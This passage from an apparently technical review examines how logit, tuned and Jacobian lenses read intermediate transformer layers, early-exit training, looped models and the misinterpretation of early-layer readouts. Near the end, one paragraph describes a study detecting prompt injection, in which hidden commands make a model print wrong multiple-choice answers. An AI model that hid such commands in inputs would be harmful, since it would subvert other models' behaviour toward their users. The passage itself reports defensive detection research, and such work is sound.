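The middle layer's perplexity improved greatly in both models, but its MMLU score in Llama2 7B barely changed. MMLU requires a choice among only four options, and the original middle layer already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. In Llama2 13B, the original middle layer scored 49.2%, not far below the last layer's 55.2%, even though its perplexity on Wikipedia was 507. Its states already held much of the information needed to choose an answer, and unrelated tokens disrupted the readout only when every token in the vocabulary was a candidate.

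Even after the new training, the middle layer answered far fewer TriviaQA questions than the full model. A written answer takes several tokens, so small errors add up, and the later layers probably also retrieve facts that the middle layer lacks.

The best evidence for a layer nearer the start comes from speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts several tokens and a full model checks them. When the first 8 layers of the retrained Llama2 7B drafted news summaries, the full 32-layer model accepted 68.9% of the drafted tokens. Without that check, the 8-layer summaries scored only 0.012 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 0.079 for the full model.

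The training that improved early predictions made the last layer's predictions worse, mainly in Llama3 8B. Its MMLU score fell by 6 points, and its score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 54.2% to 45.0%. The original models had not been trained on the extra text, so some of the change may come from the data. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) similarly reports that training intermediate outputs together with the final one significantly degraded the final output in Gemma models converted to reuse their layers.

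### Newer ways to train early predictions

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Telescopic Language Models*, trained a 20-layer model of 200 million parameters by scoring the full model and one randomly chosen depth at each step. Every depth became usable, with perplexity falling smoothly from 81 after one layer to 15 after all twenty. When they scored only three fixed depths during training, perplexity at most other depths was between 100 and 100,000. The full model was again modestly worse than a separately trained model of the same size, with a perplexity of 14.99 compared with 13.98.

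The first layer's 81 is far worse than the full stack's result, even though training pushed that layer directly to predict the next token. A single layer can do little to combine words or retrieve facts, so training can make its prediction readable without making it accurate. The exact figure may not apply to an ordinary transformer, because this model's first layers are narrower than its later ones.

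In *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each section of the network learns from its own prediction, and no gradient passes between sections. A small auxiliary head turns each section's state into a prediction through a read-only copy of the final unembedding. In a 24-layer, 1.3-billion-parameter model with four sections, these predictions matched the model's final top token 71% to 75% of the time. In an ordinarily trained model, direct readouts of intermediate layers matched the final top token 16% to 51% of the time. This comparison gives SOLO an advantage, because its auxiliary heads process the state further before the unembedding. The full SOLO model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 23.59, compared with 21.61 after ordinary training.

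Yin and colleagues also tested whether all sections need to use the same coordinates. In a 40-million-parameter model, they gave each section a differently rotated copy of a trained unembedding. Rotation preserves everything the matrix can express, yet perplexity rose by up to 13.3. They explain that each section inherits its input's coordinates through the running sum, so it has to convert them to match a differently rotated unembedding. A transformer can therefore use shared coordinates easily when training scores every section.

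### What a trained exit shows about an ordinary model

These experiments show that the usual transformer design allows much earlier predictions than ordinary training produces, but not that an ordinary model already has those predictions in a hidden form. LayerSkip changes the layers' weights as well as the fit between their states and the unembedding, so after 52 billion tokens of further training, layer 16 of Llama2 7B may compute things it did not compute before.

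*AdaDecode* (2025) trained new output matrices for intermediate layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while keeping the model itself frozen. At these layers, the original unembedding mostly gave low probabilities to the tokens the model went on to write, while the new matrices approximated the model's predictions well. Since training didn't change the intermediate states, they already contained useful information about the next token. However, a new matrix, like a tuned lens, can also learn part of what later layers would have done.

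Zhang and colleagues took a model with three fixed exits and retrained only the output part at a depth that training had never scored. This removed most of the failure, but that depth was still about six times worse than one trained end to end. Most of the bad readout in that model therefore came from a mismatch with the output part, and the rest came from the state itself. The mismatch may be larger there than in an ordinary transformer because the three exits have separate output parts.

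### Looped models under the Jacobian lens

A looped model passes the hidden state through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares two such models with Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 separate layers. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and its training scores the output after every loop. Huginn repeats a core of four layers. Its training scores only the final output but varies the number of repetitions at random.

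On eight prompts, Wang and Reid measured how often the logit lens's top token matched the token the model produced next. In Ouro, the rate was 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop and 64% to 71% at the loop ends. In Huginn, it was 15% to 25% at every depth of the repeated core. In Qwen, it never exceeded 9% between layers 8 and 40.

Ouro's states therefore become readable and unreadable again several times in one pass. The state at the end of the first loop, a quarter of the way through the computation, is far easier to decode than the state in the middle of the fourth. Wang and Reid conclude that states are "readable exactly where training made them readable". The boundary isn't quite that sharp, since on Wikipedia text the top token one layer before the final output already matches the final one 71% of the time.

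The Jacobian lens's readouts also depended on which loop end it was fitted to. Wang and Reid first fitted the lens to the model's final state, as usual, and it read out punctuation throughout Ouro's first three loops. They then fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop. On a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the new lenses gave "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second, so the punctuation had come from the original lens. At the end of each loop, Ouro puts its result into a form that the unembedding can decode, and the next loop changes that form in ways that an average linear map can't capture.

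Ouro also uses the concepts that these lenses find. When Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in loops 2 to 4, the answer changed to match the new concept in 38% of trials. Replacing the concept only in loop 2 changed the answer in 21% of trials, because later loops often rebuilt the original concept from the prompt.

The readouts from the first layers still showed few relevant concepts. When Qwen was asked what the largest land animal eats, its readouts below layer 20 didn't include related but unspoken concepts such as "food". In Huginn, the lens found 5 instances of the tracked concepts in the first stretch of layers and 31 to 44 in each stretch through the middle of the network. The early states may contain such concepts anyway, because the Jacobian lens misses any content that isn't affecting its target.

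Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn is weakly readable at every depth because training with random repetition counts made its output layers work with states from many depths. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, since the three models also differ in size, data and design. Ouro gives stronger evidence that training controls readability, because the readable states at the loop ends and the unreadable states between them belong to the same model.

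## What an early-layer readout can and cannot explain

In Ouro, logit-lens readouts alternate between sensible and senseless several times in one pass, but this is unlikely to mean that the model loses its answer in the middle of every loop. People often make a similar inference about the first layers of ordinary models. They look at a chart of readouts and conclude that a model "knows nothing yet", "considered" one word before another, or "decides" at a particular layer.

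### "The model knows nothing yet"

A hidden state can encode a word that is missing from the readout. When the input token was a country's name, the J-lens gave no country's name in the very first layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the hidden state had just started as the embedding of that token. Linear probes also recovered counts from Qwen3-8B that the unembedding could hardly decode.

The claim that an early layer lacks the information needed for the model's answer can't be literally true of the whole layer. When a transformer processes a prompt, each layer receives only the hidden states from the previous layer. The states after the first layer, taken together over all token positions, therefore determine everything the model goes on to compute from that prompt. Such a claim could be true only if it specifies the position, the information and the method, as in "no linear probe recovers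 the capital from the last token's state after layer 5".

One readout of a model can also miss information that another finds. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) studies models that produce both text and images, and compares a method that turns hidden states into pictures with lenses that turn them into tokens. A token readout succeeds if the right object's name is among the top ten tokens. At the best of the later token positions, the logit lens found the object in most questions put to SenseNova-U1, and the pictures showed it too. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens found the object but the pictures did not show it. Someone with only the pictures would have concluded that the object was missing from HunyuanImage-3.0's hidden states.

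### "The model considered this word first"

Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One student looking for gender stereotypes entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The token "steward" ranked high at several intermediate layers, but the top token at the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

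The early-layer readout of "steward" would look the same whether the state represented a candidate for the next word or only the topic of air travel, which also raises the score of "steward". The readout therefore can't establish that the model started with a stereotype and then corrected it, because that would require "steward" to be a candidate that later layers reject. The student was rightly unsure how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior" from it.

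The top word in a readout may also be a poor guide to how the state affects the model's output. In the Eiffel Tower example, the readout of the state at "Tower" ranks "France" above "Paris". But when Lincroft and colleagues copied that state into a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". This single demonstration shows that the top word and the state's effect can differ, but not how often they do.

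Even a word that ranks first in layer after layer may owe its place to the lens. The argument that Belrose and colleagues make from rational belief shows why. If you expect to think this evening that the chance of rain is 30%, you should think so now, because any reason to expect a lower estimate later is already a reason to lower it. Let $q_\ell$ be the readout after layer $\ell$ and $p$ the model's final distribution. If the readouts were the beliefs of a rational agent that learns more at each layer, then for every token $v$

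$$q_\ell(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(v) \mid \text{information at layer } \ell\right]$$

Averaging both sides over many texts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[q_\ell(v)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[p(v)\right]$$

A word's probability can rise in one text and fall in another, but its average over all texts must stay the same from layer to layer. The logit lens breaks this rule badly, as its large bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B shows.

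Belrose and colleagues describe the consequence of the lens's bias as a bet. Suppose an early readout gives "]]" a probability of 20% on average, but the token comes next in only one text in 1,000. An agent that believed the readout would pay 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if "]]" comes next. Someone who knew about the bias could sell the agent a ticket for each of 1,000 texts, collecting $200 and paying out about $1.

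When "]]" fades from a chart in the later layers, most of the change has nothing to do with the text. The early "]]" is a decoding error, so its fading doesn't show that the model revised a prediction.

The argument assumes a rational agent, but a model could in principle produce systematically bad predictions in early layers and correct them in later ones. Still, a fixed correction to the decoder removes most of the bias without changing the model, so the bias more likely comes from the decoder.

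The rule applies only to averages over all texts. If a chart includes only texts where the model ends up answering "Paris", the probability of "Paris" has to rise toward the last layer, even for a perfectly rational agent, because the outcome determined which texts to include. Many charts of a model "reaching its decision" use this kind of selection.

### "The answer is decided at layer k"

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that when the correct answer to a factual question is a single token, it first becomes the top-ranked token in the readout around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. These layer numbers depend on using the tuned lens, requiring the answer to rank first rather than just in the top ten, and counting the first time it does so, even if it later drops.

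Figures in *Darkness Visible* (2026) show the effect of two of these choices. The paper decodes every layer of a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens of text and checks whether the top token is the actual next one. The last column is a running total, starting from the embedding, of the paper's figures for how many tokens the tuned lens first gets right at each layer.

| After layer | Logit lens correct | Tuned lens correct | Tuned lens correct here or earlier |
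|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 28.3% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 40.2% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 46.9% |

We can define the model's halfway point as the layer where the readout reaches half its final accuracy of 39%. This is layer 8 with the logit lens and layer 7 with the tuned lens. It is layer 6 if a token counts as correct from the first layer where the readout gets it right. These differences are small in a 12-layer model, but they come from the choice of measure, since the states are the same.

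The last row shows a larger problem with first crossings. The tuned lens is right at some layer for about 47% of tokens but at the last layer for only 39%. About one in six of the tokens it gets right are therefore wrong by the end, so a first crossing can't be treated as a final decision. Some of these early successes are probably chance matches on common words.

How early a readout seems to work also depends on how high a token must rank to count. For the linear shortcuts of Yom Din and colleagues, early agreement with GPT-2's final output roughly doubled when a place in the model's top ten was enough. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* finds a sharper contrast when Pythia-6.9B labels film reviews. The two permitted answers, "positive" and "negative", usually reach the top ranks within the first half of the network, but on average "positive" stays ahead until the last layer. The answer "negative"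 therefore appears about halfway through if a top-two place is enough, but only at the end if it must rank first.

The choice of questions also matters, because the first token of a correct answer appears later when the answer has several tokens (around layer 25 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B) than when it has only one. Wrong answers did not show this delay.

Using the last crossing doesn't remove the dependence on the lens. Belrose and colleagues compared the layer where Pythia 12B's answer stops changing with how late in training the model settled on that answer. On some tasks, the two lenses gave rank correlations of opposite sign. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and -0.340 with the logit lens. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, it was 0.409 and -0.099. Examples that the model learned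 late therefore tend to settle in later layers under the tuned lens, but in earlier layers under the logit lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a related effect in a model trained to have readable components, where the computation behind a completion becomes visible several layers earlier with a tuned lens than with the logit lens.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) make a strong claim of this kind in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They gave four models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at every layer, with 1 as the top rank. They then tracked the average rank of the letter that the model finally chose. The hard decision layer is their name for the layer where this rank improves most. In Qwen3-4B, it is layer 25 of 36 on all four sets of questions. On one set, the average rank goes from 2.31 to 1.04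 in a single step. On another, accuracy is 26% before that layer and 87% from that layer on.

A change this sharp needs an explanation, but the definition would find a decision layer in any model. The chosen letter's average rank starts near 2.5, the average for a random order, and has to reach 1 at the end because the chosen letter is the one that ranks first there. One layer will therefore always have the largest improvement, even if that improvement is weak. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the supposed decision layer on the MMLU-Pro questions is layer 18, where the final choice still has an average rank of 1.97 and accuracy is 45%, compared with 59% at the end.

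The labels also affect the result. With letters, Qwen's accuracy from layer 25 on was 70%, close to its final 72%. When the researchers used roman numerals for the same questions, it was 57%, well short of the final 77%. If the model chose an option at layer 25, changing the option's label should make little difference. The model may instead choose earlier, in some other form, and convert that choice into the label to print at layer 25. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used only the logit lens, and they acknowledge that they tracked only the standard labels and that intermediate layers may represent the same option as "b" or "second". If a probe could predict the final choice from layer 20, and patching showed that the layer 20 state carries that choice, this would place the decision before layer 25.

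In each of these cases, the layer number depends on the model, lens, threshold and questions, so reporting it as a property of the model alone is a mistake.

### How careful studies limit their claims

*The Latin Substrate* uses readouts from the last ten layers to examine whether models convert words into Latin letters as an intermediate step between one script and another. It treats the readouts only as signs of what can be decoded. A romanized fragment counts only if it is the top token and has a probability above 0.1, which excludes nearly flat distributions.

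Another precaution is to check whether a result holds under a different measure. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration of Zero-Shot* (2026) measures how far a fake-news detector's confidence departs from its accuracy. It calculates confidence once from the top token in the whole vocabulary and once from only the two answer letters. The large effects are nearly the same either way, but one small effect can change sign, and the study bases no claim on it. The study also notes that the top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter, and it looks for the signal in the upper layers.

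*Silent Dissent* (2026) tests whether a model that gives in to a majority still represents the premise it started from. It measures how often a name from that premise appears among the top 100 tokens, then subtracts the rate for an unrelated control name. The test uses both the logit lens and the J-lens over a range of layers chosen in advance, and excludes the last layer because the two lenses are identical there.

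### Controls and what they rule out

Early-layer readouts are the least reliable, so a study of them needs such checks more than most studies do. Each control below rules out a different ordinary explanation for a striking readout.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled positions | Scores each readout against the answer for another position or text | The word appears everywhere, because it is common or the lens overrates it |
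| Random directions | Decodes or erases random vectors of the same size | Any vector would give such a readout, or any damage would change the output as much |
| A second readout | Decodes the same states with a different lens | The pattern comes from one decoder |
| A probe | Trains a classifier for the information and tests it on new examples | The information is missing because the lens doesn't show it |
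| An intervention | Changes the state and runs the remaining layers | The information is present but has no effect on the output |

Suppose "Paris" is among the top ten tokens in 30% of early readouts from texts about France, and in 28% of those from texts about Italy. The 30% is then almost no evidence that the readouts reflect France. The control name in *Silent Dissent* serves the same purpose as shuffling.

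Agreement between two lenses is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share errors. The logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens all use the same unembedding, and two tuned lenses trained on the same outputs can both produce predictions that the model itself computes only in later layers. Disagreement is often more informative, because it means at least one readout is misleading for the question being asked.

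Probe results need similar care. Barez and colleagues note that research between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in networks, and that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from its presence.

An intervention needs its own control. Erasing a direction may change the model's answer simply by damaging the hidden state, so the effect has to be larger than that of erasing a random direction.

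### Better answers from subtracting early scores

An early readout can be useful even if it explains nothing. In 2023, Chuang and colleagues introduced DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", which tries to make a model's answers more factual by comparing its last layer with an earlier one. The idea is that facts gain probability in the higher layers, so a token whose probability has grown a lot deserves more weight. At each step, DoLa scores a token $v$ as

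$$F(v) = \log p_L(v) - \log p_m(v)$$

where $p_L$ is the final distribution and $p_m$ is the logit-lens distribution at an earlier layer $m$. From a set of candidate layers, it picks the one whose distribution differs most from the final one. It considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the top token's. A softmax then turns the scores into new probabilities.

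Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, and its last layer gives "Sydney" 45%, "Canberra" 40% and "the" 10%. An earlier layer gives them 10%, 2% and 50%. Between the two layers, their probabilities change by factors of 4.5, 20 and 0.2. DoLa scales these factors to add up to 100%, which gives 18%, 81% and 1%, so "Canberra" becomes the most likely answer. Without the cutoff, a rare fragment that goes from 0.00001% to 0.01% would score higher than all three, because its probability has grown a thousandfold.

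DoLa's formula uses only the numbers 10%, 2% and 50%. Its output would be the same if the 10% and 2% came from a fixed table of word frequencies in which "Sydney" is five times as common as "Canberra". Any second distribution that favours the wrong answer relative to the right one would work. DoLa's success therefore can't show that the model first believed the answer was "Sydney", or even that the early state contains anything about Australia.

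*Steering off Course* (2025) later found smaller benefits from DoLa when testing a wider range of models on TruthfulQA and FACTOR, two tests of factual accuracy. Outside the original Llama models and Pythia, most improvements were not statistically significant, and some scores fell slightly for Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B. In the layer-by-layer readouts, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both started low and began to rise at the same layer. If early layers don't favour the incorrect answer, subtracting their scores can do little to correct it. The early layers may still distinguish the two answers in a way the logit lens doesn't show, but DoLa uses only the logit-lens scores.

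Other methods keep the general idea and change or replace the early readout. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that no single layer suits every token, and uses the trend across layers instead. *PruneCD* (2025) contrasts the full model with a copy that lacks some layers, and reports better factual output than earlier methods. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the layer from attention patterns instead of comparing word distributions, and reports gains that match or exceed DoLa's on the same two tests. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on the particular words in an early readout.

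Belrose and colleagues' attempt to detect prompt injection with the tuned lens supports the same distinction. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a model's input to change its behaviour. The researchers gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice prompts, some with an added command to print a wrong answer, and recorded the tuned lens's scores for the permitted answers at every layer. A detector trained on these scores from normal prompts alone separated normal from injected prompts perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector that measured how unusual the middle layer's hidden state was, without decoding any words, worked equally well, so detection did not require the readouts.

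### Readouts as a source of hypotheses

The logit lens remains popular because it needs no training, adds little more than one matrix multiplication per layer, and gives readable results. In the workshop held by Lincroft and colleagues, nine of the ten students who finished the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour on their own prompts. One commented that the method only "point[s] to interesting behavior", and several wanted a way to test what they had seen.

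*The Latin Substrate* followed up on romanized fragments in the readouts by looking for the attention heads that control which script a model writes in. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers copied the outputs of five heads from a run in Devanagari, Hindi's usual script, into runs where the prompt was in Latin letters. When they did this at every step, the model switched to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying the outputs of five random heads, or of the five with the smallest effects, never changed the script. The same approach worked for most of the other languages tested, including Russian and Greek.

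The experiment confirms that these heads control the script, but it doesn't test whether the model spells words in Latin letters before converting them. The heads could choose the output script with or without that step. One of the most important of the five heads is in layer 20, below the ten layers that the researchers had examined with the logit lens. They found it because they patched heads throughout the network, not only in the layers where the readouts made sense.
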